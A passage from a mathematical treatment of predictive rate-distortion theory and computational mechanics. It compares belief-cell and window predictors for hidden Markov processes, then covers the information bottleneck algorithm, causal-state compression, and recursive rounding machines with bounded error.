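For the two-regime model with w = 0.01, the distortion is at most 0.0025 nats (0.0036 bits), an eighth of the earlier bound. Repeating the calculation with u and z swapped shows that every predicted probability is within 5% of the true one, even after a very unusual past. The 18 cells therefore also satisfy the worst-case log-ratio criterion, with ε of about 0.05.

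The condition on m matters. Suppose a cell contains one belief that assigns probability 0 to a hidden state and another that assigns it probability w, and that only this state can emit a certain symbol. The mean belief then gives the symbol a probability of about w/2 when the true probability is 0 or w. The resulting loss is of order w, so the linear bound has the right order for such cells.

### When cells need less memory than windows

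Marzen and Crutchfield's exponents imply that cells need fewer states than windows when dim₀ is below h₀/λ, and fewer bits to encode when dim₁ is below h/λ. The quadratic bound changes the comparison for the two-regime model, which otherwise seems to favour windows on both measures.

| Exponent for the two-regime model | Windows | Cells, loss of order w | Cells, loss of order w² |
|---|---|---|---|
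| Number of states | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Coding cost | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

With the halved exponents, cells and windows need nearly the same number of states, but cells take fewer bits to encode. Each tenfold cut in distortion adds about 0.6 bits to the entropy of the cell and about 0.8 bits to the entropy of the window.

Cells are never behind on coding cost if the model has two hidden states and only positive probabilities. (This leaves out the trivial models whose symbols are independent.) The loss of a window predictor depends on the average squared length of the intervals of belief that the windows leave open. A few words with long intervals can dominate this average, so the loss falls no faster than e^(−2cL), which means that λ is at most 2c. Jurgens and Crutchfield note that h/c is an upper bound on dim₁ even if the ranges of the maps overlap. Together these give

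dim₁/2 ≤ h/(2c) ≤ h/λ.

The original comparison put cells at a disadvantage because λ accounts for the quadratic effect of small errors in the belief, but the exponents for cells did not.

Cells have the largest advantage over windows when a process forgets slowly, because the window exponents then grow without limit while the dimensions never exceed N − 1. In the Even Process, the observer eventually becomes certain of the state, so any grid that separates the two certain beliefs gives a perfect predictor, but no finite window does.

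In the published version, Marzen and Crutchfield conclude that cells can outperform windows in many situations. They add that counterexamples exist but are hard to find, because calculating λ accurately requires at least an approximation of the set of beliefs. They list a rigorous counterexample as an open problem.

### Three models with three hidden states

Marzen and Crutchfield estimate the box-counting dimension for three models, each with three hidden states. They generate 10,000 beliefs for one model and 30,000 for each of the others, then count the occupied boxes, K, at side lengths w = 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/300. The slopes of straight lines fitted to log K against log(1/w) give dimensions of about 0.3, 1.8 and 1.9.

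The two larger values come from the same model, which has three regimes and three symbols, with different probabilities of changing regime. Each regime emits its own symbol with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2. When the regime changes with probability 0.3 per step, the estimated dimension is about 1.8. When it changes with probability 0.1, evidence accumulates for longer, the beliefs spread over more of the triangle, and the estimate rises to 1.9, close to the maximum of 2.

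All transition probabilities in this model are positive, so the quadratic bound applies. With a dimension of 1.8, the exponent is then 0.9, and cutting the distortion tenfold takes about 8 times as many cells. If the loss were of order w, the same improvement would take about 63 times as many.

The model with dimension 0.3 behaves differently. State A always emits a 0 and moves to C, while B and C always emit a 1. A 0 therefore tells the observer that the process is now in C. After n further 1s, the probability of C is

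1 / (4 × 1.5ⁿ − 3),

and A and B share the rest equally. So there is one belief for each n. They converge to a limit, and each additional 1 shrinks the remaining distance to about two thirds. The number of occupied cells then grows only like log(1/w), which is slower than any power of 1/w, and the true box-counting dimension is 0. The reported 0.3 is the slope of a curve that is still flattening at the widths they used. The estimates of 1.8 and 1.9 rest on the same range of widths and may also shift on finer grids.

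### A source whose beliefs only count zeros

The Simple Nonunifilar Source has two hidden states. In state A it always emits a 0, and it moves to B with probability p. In state B it emits a 1 and returns to A with probability q, and otherwise emits a 0 and stays. After a 1, the source is always in state A, so the belief depends only on n, the number of 0s since the last 1.

With p = q = 1/2, the probability of state B after n zeros is n/(n + 1). The long-run probability of having seen exactly n zeros since the last 1 is (n + 1)/2^(n+2). The statistical complexity is the entropy of this distribution, about 2.71 bits.

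Predictors for such a process lose very little, because a cell that contains only one belief causes no loss. Marzen and Crutchfield therefore multiply their bound by a factor that should equal the probability that the current cell contains more than one belief. Formula B5 in the preprint instead uses the probability that the cell contains exactly one belief. They say the factor tends to zero for countable sets of beliefs, which is true only of the correct version. The main text of the published paper corrects the factor to 1 minus the sum that gives the probability of exactly one belief, but the next sentence still gives the limit of that sum as 0, when it should be 1.

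With p = q = 1/2, the beliefs for n and n + 1 zeros are 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) apart, so a grid of width w separates the beliefs for n up to about 1/√w. The beliefs for larger n all lie within about √w of the end of the segment, and covering them takes roughly another 1/√w cells. The total is roughly 2/√w occupied cells, or about 20 for w = 0.01, so the box-counting dimension is 1/2, in agreement with the preprint. The information dimension is 0 because the entropy of the cells is at most 2.71 bits for any w.

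Here the number of cells grows only like log(1/d), more slowly than the power of 1/d in the general bound. Only counts beyond about 1/√w share cells, and the probability of a count of at least n is (n + 2)/2^(n+1), so the distortion falls exponentially with the number of cells. A predictor that distinguishes the counts 0 to 9 and puts all larger counts into one class has 11 states and loses less than 0.00001 bits of information about the whole future.

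A window of ten symbols makes exactly the same useful distinctions, but it uses 144 states where 11 are enough. This source never emits two 1s in a row, so 144 windows of length ten are possible. The extra states come from recording symbols before the last 1, which have no bearing on the future.

If p and q differ, the beliefs converge geometrically, and the number of cells they occupy grows like log(1/w). The last scaling formula in the preprint's appendix gives (1/w)² instead, which cannot be right because a grid on a segment of length 1 has only about 1/w cells in total. The caption of the accompanying figure has (log 1/w)², so the formula is evidently missing a logarithm. Even the square seems to come from the plotted range, because the appendix's expression for the beliefs implies a single power of the logarithm in the limit. The published text applies (1/w)² to the case p = q = 1/2,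 where it again exceeds the total number of cells and contradicts the exponent of 1/2 in the appendix. None of this affects the main point that the loss falls exponentially with the number of cells, from which Marzen and Crutchfield predict how large a model a given amount of data can support.

### How quickly exact prediction accumulates distinctions

A predictor that must lose no predictive information cannot fix a cell width in advance, because it has to keep every distinction between beliefs that still affects its predictions. For many processes the number of these distinctions keeps growing, and *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) measures how fast.

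Let U be the current belief, X the next symbol and U′ the belief after it. The ambiguity rate is the uncertainty about the previous belief and the latest symbol that remains when the new belief is known:

h_a = H[X, U | U′].

It measures how much about the past a perfect predictor can discard at each step. Since U and X determine U′, the joint entropy of all three is H[U] + h, and it is also H[U′] + h_a. Therefore

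H[U′] − H[U] = h − h_a.

The entropy of the belief grows by the entropy rate minus the ambiguity rate. If the two rates are equal, the memory needed for perfect prediction stays constant.

A predictor can discard information in three situations: when two symbols have the same effect on the belief, when different symbols take different beliefs to the same new belief, and when one symbol takes several beliefs to the same new belief. The third occurs in the Simple Nonunifilar Source, where a 1 resets the count to zero.

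For that source with p = q = 1/2, the count that a 1 erases has an entropy of 2.71 bits, and a 1 occurs once in every four symbols on average. The ambiguity rate is therefore 0.68 bits per symbol. This equals the entropy rate, so the entropy of the belief does not grow. In the two-regime model, the new belief always determines both the latest symbol and the previous belief, so the ambiguity rate is zero. The entropy that a perfect predictor must store therefore grows by 0.88 bits with every symbol.

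Jurgens and Crutchfield use the ambiguity rate to correct the formula for the information dimension when the ranges of the maps overlap. For two hidden states, the corrected formula is dim₁ = (h − h_a)/c, and they conjecture a similar correction for more hidden states. One of their examples has two hidden states, three symbols and an entropy rate of 1.56 bits. The uncorrected formula gives a dimension of 1.38, which is impossible on a line segment. Subtracting their estimated ambiguity rate of 0.45 bits lowers the dimension to 0.98.

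Peter Grassberger, a physicist who introduced the equivalent of causal states in 1986, rejects this estimate in *On three papers by Jurgens & Crutchfield* (2024). He computed the forecasts in the same example and found that no two histories of fewer than 12 symbols led to the same forecasts and that the spread between forecasts did not vanish as the histories grew longer. If every history needs its own forecast, the predictor can discard nothing, and the ambiguity rate is 0. In his view, Jurgens and Crutchfield confused overlaps between sets of beliefs with overlaps between their closures, which also include the limit points that only infinite pasts reach. He also holds that causal states are always countable, because any real observer has seen only finitely many symbols.

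Much of this disagreement comes from how a past is defined. For an observer who started at a definite time, Grassberger is right. There are only countably many finite histories, and if no two of them lead to the same belief, the entropy of the belief grows at the full entropy rate. Jurgens and Crutchfield consider infinite pasts, and where the ranges of the maps overlap, two pasts with different latest symbols can lead to exactly the same belief. Their numerical estimate also divides the segment into 400 cells, so it measures how often different pasts become indistinguishable at that resolution.

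This resolution is what matters for a predictor with finite memory. A set and its closure have the same box-counting dimension, so the number of cells grows at the same rate under either definition. In the two-regime model, a gap separates the two ranges, so the dispute doesn't arise.

For processes whose statistical complexity is infinite, Grassberger also proposes a different measure of complexity, an exponent α. He expects the entropy of an approximate predictor's states to grow like δh^(−α), where δh is the predictor's excess log loss. A cell's excess log loss on the next symbol is at most its distortion, which is at most Nw. For any finite hidden Markov model, the entropy of the cells therefore grows no faster than log(1/δh), and α is 0. The exponent could distinguish processes that depend more heavily on the past, but finite hidden Markov models are instead distinguished by the factor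 in front of the logarithm, which is at most dim₁/2 when the beliefs stay away from the boundary of the simplex.

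## Rate-distortion curves for prediction

Windows and cells are two ways of grouping pasts, and another summary might reach the same accuracy with less memory. Rate-distortion theory, the theory of lossy compression, gives a lower bound on the memory that any summary, including a randomized one, needs to reach a given accuracy.

### Shannon's question

Shannon proved that a noisy channel can carry messages almost without error as long as the source produces information more slowly than the channel's capacity. He also asked how few bits per symbol are enough when the source is too fast but the receiver tolerates a certain amount of error. Marzen and Crutchfield argue that natural systems lack sufficient capacity far more often than not, because sensors and memories rarely capture everything.

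The rate-distortion function B(D) is the smallest number of bits per symbol that keeps the average error at D or below. (Most authors write R(D), but R stands for a predictive feature here.) The definition allows codes that handle many symbols together. In *Subjective Distortion* (2026), an encoder reads n independent symbols and sends one of about 2^(nB) messages, and a decoder turns the message into n guesses. A distortion function scores each guess. The pair (B, D) is achievable if there are codes whose average score comes down to D as n grows.

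Suppose we encode a sequence of fair coin flips and count each wrong guess as an error of 1. Storing 80% of the flips and guessing the rest gets 90% right on average and takes 0.8 bits per flip. Coding long sequences jointly achieves the same accuracy with 0.531 bits per flip, which is 1 minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads one time in ten.

B(D) never increases with D, and it is convex. If two codes achieve different points, using each for half of the symbols achieves the midpoint, so the curve cannot lie above the line segment between them.

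Shannon's rate-distortion theorem takes the codes out of the calculation:

B(D) = min I[X ; X̂],

where the minimum runs over all noisy assignments P(x̂ | x) with average distortion at most D. For the coin, the best assignment copies each flip and gets it wrong one time in ten.

### The past as the source

For a predictor, the source symbol is a whole past x, and the codeword is the value r of a predictive feature. Marzen and Crutchfield (2016), in *Predictive Rate-Distortion for Infinite-Order Markov Processes*, the published version of their preprint on the limits of windows, measure distortion by relative entropy:

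D(x, r) = Σ P(future | x) ln [P(future | x) / P(future | r)], summed over futures.

Its average over pasts and feature values is the predictive distortion d(R). The predictive rate-distortion curve is then

B(d) = min I[past ; R], over all features R with I[past ; future | R] ≤ d.

At d = E the curve is at zero. At d = 0 it reaches the statistical complexity, if that is finite. No predictor with distortion d can keep fewer than B(d) bits about the past. Some simple features of the two-regime model give points on or above its curve:

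| Feature | Bits kept about the past | Distortion d, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.125 |
| Last symbol, kept 53% of the time | 0.53 | 0.063 |
| Last symbol, misrecorded one time in ten | 0.53 | 0.051 |
| Last symbol | 1.00 | 0.008 |
| Last two symbols | 1.89 | 0.0008 |

The two features that keep 0.53 bits show why the theory allows random assignment. Discarding the last symbol about half the time loses predictive power in proportion to the memory it saves. Recording the symbol with occasional errors saves the same memory but loses less predictive power, because a symbol that is right nine times out of ten still moves the forecast most of the way to where the exact symbol would put it. Random assignment, also called soft assignment, gives each past x a probability P(r | x) of going to each feature value r. A hard partition into windows or cells is the special case in which all these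 probabilities are 0 or 1.

### The bottleneck objective and its algorithm

To trace the curve, one fixes a price instead of a distortion. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, minimise

I[past ; R] − β I[R ; future]

over all soft assignments. (Their formulation covers any pair of variables, and the past and the future are one case.) The multiplier β sets how many bits of memory one bit of prediction is worth. At β = 0 the best feature stores nothing, and as β grows the best feature becomes more and more detailed. Since I[R ; future] = E − d, each solution lies at the point where the curve has slope −β.

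Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives three equations, and each one determines a distribution that the others use. The algorithm applies them in turn:

1. Choose β and a number of feature values, and start from random probabilities P(r | x).
2. Compute how often each value occurs: P(r) = Σ P(r | x) P(x), summed over pasts.
3. Compute the forecast that goes with each value, which is the average forecast of the pasts assigned to it: P(future | r) = Σ P(future | x) P(r | x) P(x) / P(r).
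4. Reassign the pasts: P(r | x) = P(r) e^(−β D(x, r)) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities of each past sum to one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until nothing changes, and record the memory and the distortion.

Step 4 assigns a past mostly to the values whose forecasts resemble its own, with more weight on values that are already common. When β is small, poor matches get more of the probability. If the last symbol of the two-regime model is the only past available and β is a little above 8, the optimal encoding records that symbol wrongly one time in ten.

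Each step lowers I[past ; R] + β d(R), so the procedure converges, but possibly not to the global minimum. In ordinary rate-distortion problems, where the possible guesses are fixed in advance, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm always reaches the unique minimum. Here the forecasts change along with the assignments. The objective is convex in each of the three distributions but not in all of them jointly, and Tishby and colleagues point out that their convergence proof does not imply a unique solution. For example, if every past has the same assignment probabilities, all the features make the same forecast, and the iteration stays at that point for any β.

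The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from many starting points. For each β, Marzen and Crutchfield ran 300 iterations from each of 500 random starts and kept the best result. If the curve was not monotonic, they increased this to 5,000 starts and 500 iterations. They still warn that some points at high distortion may not be optimal. The method was feasible only because their models had few states.

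### From relevant information to causal states

Rate-distortion theory requires someone to choose a distortion function, and Tishby and colleagues objected that this choice already decides which features of the data matter. In their formulation, the user instead chooses a second variable, such as the transcript of a speech recording, and relative entropy can then be derived as the distortion function. In a time series, the future is the natural second variable. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) soon connected the method to computational mechanics.

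In 2009, Creutzig, Globerson and Tishby worked out the past-future information bottleneck for linear systems with Gaussian inputs, which compresses a system's past inputs to predict its future outputs. A linear system maps past inputs to future outputs through its Hankel matrix, whose singular values measure how strongly independent directions of the past affect the future. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), singular value decomposition solves the problem, and the curve has an explicit formula in terms of the singular values, so no iteration or random restarts are needed.

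*Optimal Causal Inference* (Still, Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007) analyzes symbol sequences in the limit as β goes to infinity. Step 4 becomes a hard assignment of each past to the feature with the closest forecast. With enough features, that forecast is perfect and the loss is zero. Many partitions have zero loss, but any finite β still penalizes memory, so the limit is the partition into causal states, which have the smallest entropy of all perfect predictors. Without a memory penalty, every perfect predictor scores the same, and the method no longer singles out the causal states.

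The examples in Still and colleagues' work show how much the trade-off varies between processes. The sequence 00110011… repeats with period four, and its phase carries two bits about the future. Each bit of information about the future requires one bit of memory, so the best two-state feature captures one bit. In the random-random-XOR process, two fair bits are followed by a third that is 1 exactly when they differ. With pasts of three symbols and futures of two, perfect prediction captures 0.23 bits about the future and requires all 2.98 bits of the past. A model with four states instead of eight is a third of the size and captures half of the predictive information. Capturing 90% takes 70% of the full memory.

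These calculations, like all those that cluster sequences, depend on the sequence lengths chosen. They include the analysis of the Even Process that missed most of the predictable information. The part it captured required a three-state feature that stores about 1.5 bits.

### Compressing causal states instead of sequences

Marzen and Crutchfield proved that causal states can replace the past and future sequences in this problem. Compressing the past to predict the future is equivalent to compressing the ordinary causal state S⁺ to predict the reverse-time causal state S⁻. Reverse-time causal states group together futures that imply the same distribution over pasts.

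The proof has two steps. Take any feature R of the past, and build a new one that looks only at the causal state s and draws its value from P(r | s). The new feature has the same joint distribution with the causal state, and the forecasts depend on nothing else, so its distortion is the same. Its memory cannot be larger, because

I[past ; R] = I[S⁺ ; R] + I[past ; R | S⁺],

and the new feature makes the last term zero. So the best features never need more about the past than its causal state.

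Next, the future. Given its reverse-time state, a future is independent of the past and of any feature of the past. This gives

P(future | x) = P(future | S⁻) P(S⁻ | x),

and the same factorisation holds with r in place of x. In the ratio P(future | x) / P(future | r) the common factor cancels, which leaves P(S⁻ | x) / P(S⁻ | r). Relative entropy depends on the two forecasts only through this ratio, so replacing futures by their reverse-time states does not change it. The same is true of any other f-divergence, the family of distances that average a function of the ratio. It is not true of squared error.

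The algorithm is the same, except that causal states replace the sequences. For the Even Process, this reduces the table of joint probabilities to two rows and two columns.

The proof uses probabilities of infinite sequences, most of which are zero, and Marzen and Crutchfield acknowledge that a rigorous version would start from finite sequences and take a limit. They also concede that the theorem is less useful when the causal states are uncountable, and suggest approximating the process by one with finitely or countably many states. They leave open how errors in the model affect the curve.

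For a finite hidden Markov model, the curve can be approximated with two grids of belief cells. One grid divides the belief into cells of width w, and the other does the same for the belief that an observer would form by reading the future backwards. The curve computed from these cells never lies below the true one, because any feature of a cell is also a feature of the past and captures at least as much about the whole future as about the reverse cell. Each grid loses at most Nw nats of E, so the two together lose at most 2Nw.

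### Two curves and their transitions

In the Even Process, an even number of 1s since the last 0 means that an even number must follow before the next 0, and likewise for odd numbers. S⁺ therefore determines S⁻ and the other way round. Any feature keeps exactly as much about one as about the other, and the curve is a straight line:

B(d) = E − d = 0.918 − d bits.

The bottleneck objective reduces to (1 − β) I[S⁺ ; R]. The best feature stores nothing when β is below 1 and the complete causal state when β is above 1. At β = 1 every feature is equally good, and the memory jumps from 0 to 0.918 bits, which physicists would call a first-order transition. Calculations with windows of 2 to 5 symbols miss this jump and give curved functions that overestimate the memory, with several spurious transitions at larger β.

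The other curve is for the Random Insertion Process. It emits a fair bit, inserts another fair bit if the first was a 0, then emits a 1 and starts again. There are three causal states: A (about to emit the first bit), B (about to emit the inserted bit) and C (about to emit the final 1), with long-run probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Marzen and Crutchfield computed the curve numerically and found jumps at β = 1 and β = 2. Their table of joint probabilities also determines the curve exactly.

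State C always goes with one particular reverse-time state, and A and B never do. Knowing whether the process is in C is worth one bit of prediction for each bit of memory, up to 0.971 bits. Telling A from B is worth less. Half the time both lead to the same reverse-time state, and the other half of the time they lead to different ones, so a feature that keeps x bits of this distinction captures only x/2. The curve therefore consists of two straight pieces:

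| Feature | Bits kept about the past | Distortion d, bits | Slope up to this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.247 | |
| C, or not C | 0.971 | 0.275 | −1 |
| A, B or C | 1.522 | 0 | −2 |

A new feature appears when β exceeds the number of bits of memory the feature needs per bit of prediction it adds. Reversing time leaves E at 1.247 bits but changes these ratios. For the reversed process, Marzen and Crutchfield find transitions at β = 1, 2 and 5, and perfect prediction takes 1.85 bits of memory. (Their text assigns the complexities to the wrong time directions, but the table of probabilities and a figure caption are correct.) Methods that use sequences of up to 5 symbols underestimate E for this process by about 30%.

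The order in which features appear ranks the causal states by how useful they are for prediction. For a chaotic map with four causal states, A to D, Marzen and Crutchfield found that the compressed feature isolates A first, then B, and separates C from D only at larger β. Ranking the states by how predictable they make the next symbol would put C ahead of B, so a feature chosen only to predict the next symbol can keep the wrong distinctions.

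In the two-regime model, the best feature stores nothing for β below about 2.8, including β = 1. The regime flips with probability 1/5 at each step, and by a standard inequality at most (1 − 2/5)² = 0.36 of the information that a feature carries about the regime survives the step. Capturing x bits about the future therefore requires storing at least x/0.36 bits about the past. By β = 8, the noisy copy of the last symbol, which stores 0.53 bits and captures 0.074, scores better than an empty memory.

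### What the 2021 correction changed

The 2016 paper claimed that the curve separates achievable sensors from unachievable ones for any predictive distortion. *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited* (2019), which uses such curves to evaluate prediction algorithms, repeats the claim. Marzen and Crutchfield (2021) withdrew it in *Correction to: Predictive Rate-Distortion for Infinite-Order Markov Processes*, because the standard rate-distortion theorem does not apply to every predictive distortion. Relying on earlier work about when a code and a channel match, they now hold that the objective corresponds to an optimal communication system only for the predictive information bottleneck. The correction does not affect the reduction to causal states.

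Shannon's theorem still applies to the bottleneck because its distortion can be rewritten in a form that does not depend on the code. Let the decoder output a forecast q, and score it by the relative entropy between P(future | x) and q. This score is an ordinary distortion function. For each feature value r, the forecast with the lowest average score is P(future | r), so the resulting rate-distortion function is exactly B(d). Under most other divergences, the best forecast for r differs from P(future | r). A distortion calculated from P(future | r) then depends on the code, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

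Scoring forecasts by relative entropy is equivalent to scoring them by log loss, up to a constant. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) notes that Tishby and colleagues seem to have chosen mutual information on intuitive grounds, and that the connection to source coding under log loss came later. Every curve in this section uses relative entropy, so this later connection doesn't change any of them.

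### The curve when statistical complexity is infinite

If the statistical complexity is infinite, the curve is finite at every positive loss d, since a fine enough grid of cells achieves d with finitely many states, but it rises without limit as d approaches 0. The proof that the causal states emerge as β goes to infinity also fails for the two-regime model. It assumes that the feature with the closest forecast has positive probability, but in this model each causal state has probability zero.

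The curve can behave differently when the set of causal states is countable. For the Simple Nonunifilar Source, it passes through infinitely many transitions but ends at the statistical complexity of 2.71 bits. A calculation with one-symbol windows approximates this curve well at low memory, but it replaces the infinitely many transitions with one.

How fast does the curve rise in the uncountable case? For the two-regime model, each feature value r produces the forecast that belongs to the mean belief z of its pasts. Choosing features therefore amounts to approximating the belief u by z. The relative entropy between the two distributions over futures satisfies

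1.28 (u − z)² ≤ D ≤ 6.25 (u − z)² nats.

The lower bound uses only the next symbol, whose probability differs by 0.8 (u − z). The upper bound is the chi-squared distance between the beliefs, which stay between 0.2 and 0.8. Compressing the past for prediction is therefore equivalent, up to constant factors, to compressing a single number with squared error.

Kawabata and Dembo (1994), in *The rate-distortion dimension of sets and measures*, solved that problem for independent samples from a fractal set. As the distortion shrinks, the ratio of the rate to the logarithm of the distortion settles at a value fixed by the information dimension dim₁, and for self-similar fractals it depends on how the probability is spread over the set. With squared error, a resolution of w gives a distortion of about w². The dim₁ · log(1/w) bits that this resolution takes then become

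B(d) ≈ (dim₁/2) · log(1/d).

The entropy of the belief cells in the two-regime model grows at the same rate, so to leading order no other summary can use fewer bits, even one that assigns pasts at random. The previous section could give only an upper bound on this minimum. The slope also determines the β that the algorithm needs to reach a given loss d. With d in nats, β is roughly dim₁/(2d), which is 0.18/d here, or about 180 for a loss of 0.001 nats.

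A similar lower bound on D holds for every finite hidden Markov model whose beliefs all predict different futures, because some finite stretch of future symbols is enough to distinguish the beliefs. If beliefs can assign a hidden state a probability arbitrarily close to zero, the upper bound can fail, and the factor in front of the logarithm then lies between dim₁/2 and dim₁.

### Estimating a curve from data

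These calculations start from a known model, which nobody has for natural language. Hahn and Futrell made an early attempt to estimate the curve from text in *Estimating Predictive Rate-Distortion Curves via Neural Variational Inference* (2019). They trained neural networks to encode pasts and predict futures from the encoding, which gave tighter upper bounds on the curve than clustering word sequences did.

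*Characterizing information loss in a chaotic double pendulum with the Information Bottleneck* (2022) uses a related method to find the measurement of the pendulum's present state that best predicts its state at a chosen later time, with a limit on how much the measurement reveals about the present. Mutual information is hard to estimate from samples, so the method optimises bounds on it, including a contrastive lower bound on the information about the future.

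Apart from sampling error, such bounds overestimate the memory a feature uses and underestimate how much it predicts, so the estimated curve lies on or above the true one. A high estimated curve can mean either that the process is hard to compress or that the network is too weak.

### What the curve leaves out

B(d) is an average per past, and the theorem shows that it can be reached by encoding many independent pasts together. But a running predictor handles one past at a time, and its successive pasts overlap almost completely. B(d) is still a lower limit for a single predictor, but the predictor may not be able to reach it.

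The number of states can exceed the curve's minimum by much more. A machine with K states stores at most log₂ K bits, so K must be at least 2^B(d). In the two-regime model, this lower bound grows as (1/d)^0.18, but the number of cells grows roughly as (1/d)^0.27, because even the rarest cell needs its own state.

Optimal features also need not be updatable from their current value and the next symbol. Suppose the phases of the period-four sequence are numbered 0 to 3, with 0 as the next symbol in phases 0 and 1, and 1 as the next symbol in phases 2 and 3. A feature that separates even phases from odd ones keeps one bit and captures one bit. So does a feature that separates phases 0 and 1 from phases 2 and 3, so both lie at the same point on the curve. The even-odd feature is easy to update because it flips at every step. The other feature can't be updated this way. If the current phase is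 0 or 1 and the next symbol is 0, the new phase could be 1 or 2, which have different feature values.

Allowing only updatable features can therefore raise the memory needed but never lower it. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) proves this for agents that imitate an expert while seeing only part of the situation. The smallest recurrent memory is at least the rate-distortion value at each step, and can be larger even when the agent must imitate perfectly.

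Linear systems have the same gap. Chung and Tiomkin (2026), in *Dynamics Aware Past-Future Information Bottleneck*, point out that the past-future bottleneck lets every entry of the compressed Hankel matrix vary independently. A linear system's Hankel matrix repeats the same blocks along its anti-diagonals. The optimum generally breaks this pattern, so no system with an updatable state can produce that optimum. Chung and Tiomkin search only among matrices that keep the pattern. On a simulated pair of masses joined by springs, their curve stays close to the unconstrained one. At β = 2.06, their compressed system predicts trajectories with a root-mean-square error of 1.59, compared with 8.33 for a system fitted afterward to the unconstrained solution.

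Their constraint guarantees that the state can be updated, but not that it is small. An exact realisation needs at least as many state components as the rank of the matrix. The original system has four components, whereas a compressed matrix of full rank would need 14.

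## Machines that round their belief after every symbol

Belief cells and rate-distortion features cannot always be updated using only their old value and the next symbol. We call a K-state predictor a recursive machine if it computes each new state from only its old state and the next symbol.

### Merged pasts stay merged

Suppose a machine for the two-regime model stores only whether the belief is below or above 0.7. The past 0 gives a belief of 0.26 and the past 01 gives 0.656, so both put the machine in the lower cell. If a 1 arrives next, the first belief rises to 0.656 and stays in the lower cell, while the second rises to 0.767 and belongs in the upper cell. The machine has the same state and receives the same symbol in both cases, so it ends up in the same cell, which is wrong for one of the two pasts.

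Feng and Meng state the constraint as a consistency condition. If two pasts h and h′ of the same length lead to the same state, then hw and h′w also lead to the same state for every word w that can follow, because each symbol of w updates that shared state in the same way. If the update rule is the same at every step, the two pasts need not have the same length. A merger is therefore permanent. It can reduce accuracy immediately, and it can reduce it further later if the two pasts require different forecasts after the same continuation.

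Causal states satisfy the condition, because two pasts with the same distribution over futures still agree after the same further symbols. Windows satisfy it too, since two pasts that share their last L symbols still do after the same further symbols. A cut at 0.5 in the two-regime model also satisfies it, but only because F₁ maps every belief to a value above 0.615 and F₀ maps every belief to a value below 0.385, so the cell records only the last symbol. A grid chosen for its cell width will usually violate the condition.

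### Updating a belief that is already rounded

Feng and Meng avoid the problem by never using the exact belief after the start. Their machine works as follows:

1. Begin with the exact initial belief, which has a state of its own.
2. When a symbol y arrives, apply the update map F_y to the stored belief z.
3. Convert the result to log-odds, move it to the nearest point of a fixed grid, and store that point.
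4. To answer a question about a future event, treat the stored belief as if it were the true one.

The machine keeps only the label of the grid point from one symbol to the next. The builder can work out all the transitions in advance, so the machine is a table with one row per state and one column per symbol, and it meets the consistency condition automatically. However, each rounding error enters the next update. Whether the errors accumulate depends on how an update changes the distance between two beliefs.

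The plain difference |u − z| is an awkward measure of that distance, because Bayes' rule can stretch it. In the two-regime model, an unexpected symbol can enlarge a small difference by a third before the possible flip shrinks it again. Feng and Meng use the Hilbert distance instead:

d_H(u, z) = max_i ln(u_i/z_i) − min_i ln(u_i/z_i).

With two hidden states, the Hilbert distance is the difference between the two beliefs' log-odds. The reweighting step leaves the Hilbert distance unchanged for any number of states that can all emit the symbol. Bayes' rule multiplies u_i and z_i by the same emission probability, which cancels in their ratio, and rescaling adds the same constant to the logarithm of every ratio. In the two-regime model, for example, a 1 adds ln 9 to the log-odds of both beliefs. If some hidden states cannot emit the symbol, the step removes them from the comparison, which can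 reduce the distance but not increase it.

All the guaranteed shrinking comes from the transitions between hidden states. By an inequality of Garrett Birkhoff's, an update satisfies

d_H(F_y(u), F_y(z)) ≤ κ d_H(u, z),

where κ = tanh(Δ/4), and Δ is the logarithm of the largest value that P_ik P_jl / (P_il P_jk) takes over all rows i, j and columns k, l of the transition matrix P. In the two-regime model that largest value is (4/5)²/(1/5)² = 16, which gives κ = 0.6. The beliefs 0.26 and 0.656 are 1.69 apart in log-odds, and after a 1 they are 0.55 apart, well inside the bound.

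A cruder estimate uses only the range of the transition probabilities. An appendix to *Sequential Bayesian inference for static parameters in dynamic state space models* (2014) considers hidden states with continuous values and a transition density that lies between two positive numbers a and b. Each step then multiplies the distance by at most (b − a)/(b + a). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, this factor is again 0.6.

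### Why the errors do not accumulate

Let e_t be the Hilbert distance between the true belief and the stored one after t symbols, and let η be the most that one rounding can add. The new symbol updates both beliefs, which leaves them at most κ e_t apart. Rounding then moves the stored belief by at most η. By the triangle inequality,

e_{t+1} ≤ κ e_t + η.

Starting from e₀ = 0 and applying this repeatedly gives

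e_t ≤ η (1 + κ + κ² + …) = η/(1 − κ).

An error made k steps ago has shrunk to at most κ^k of its original size, so the total error stays bounded however long the machine runs. With η = (1 − κ)ε, the stored belief is never more than ε from the true one.

This bound also limits the error in the machine's predicted probability of any future event. As with belief cells, the ratio of an event's true probability to the probability the machine assigns lies between the smallest and largest of the ratios u_i/z_i. Both beliefs sum to one, so the smallest ratio is at most 1 and the largest is at least 1, and the log-ratio error cannot exceed d_H(u, z). The machine therefore meets the worst-case criterion with tolerance ε after every possible past and for every future event, however many symbols the event spans.

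The guarantee does not depend on how far ahead the event is, because differences between beliefs keep fading as future symbols arrive. Feng and Meng prove that the worst log-ratio error over all events in the next T symbols is within κ^T d_H(u, z) of the worst error over the whole future. For two beliefs 0.1 apart in the two-regime model, the worst error over the next ten symbols is within 0.0006 nats of the worst error over the whole future. The guarantee covers predictions made from the machine's current state, but a machine that generates a long continuation relies on a rounded belief at every step, and its errors add up, as the next section shows.

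### The running example at ε = 0.1

For the two-regime model, κ = 0.6 and ε = 0.1 allow a rounding error of η = 0.04. Beliefs between 0.2 and 0.8 have log-odds between −ln 4 and ln 4, a range of 2.77. A grid with spacing of at most 0.04 needs 71 points to cover this range. With the separate state for the initial belief, the machine has 72 states.

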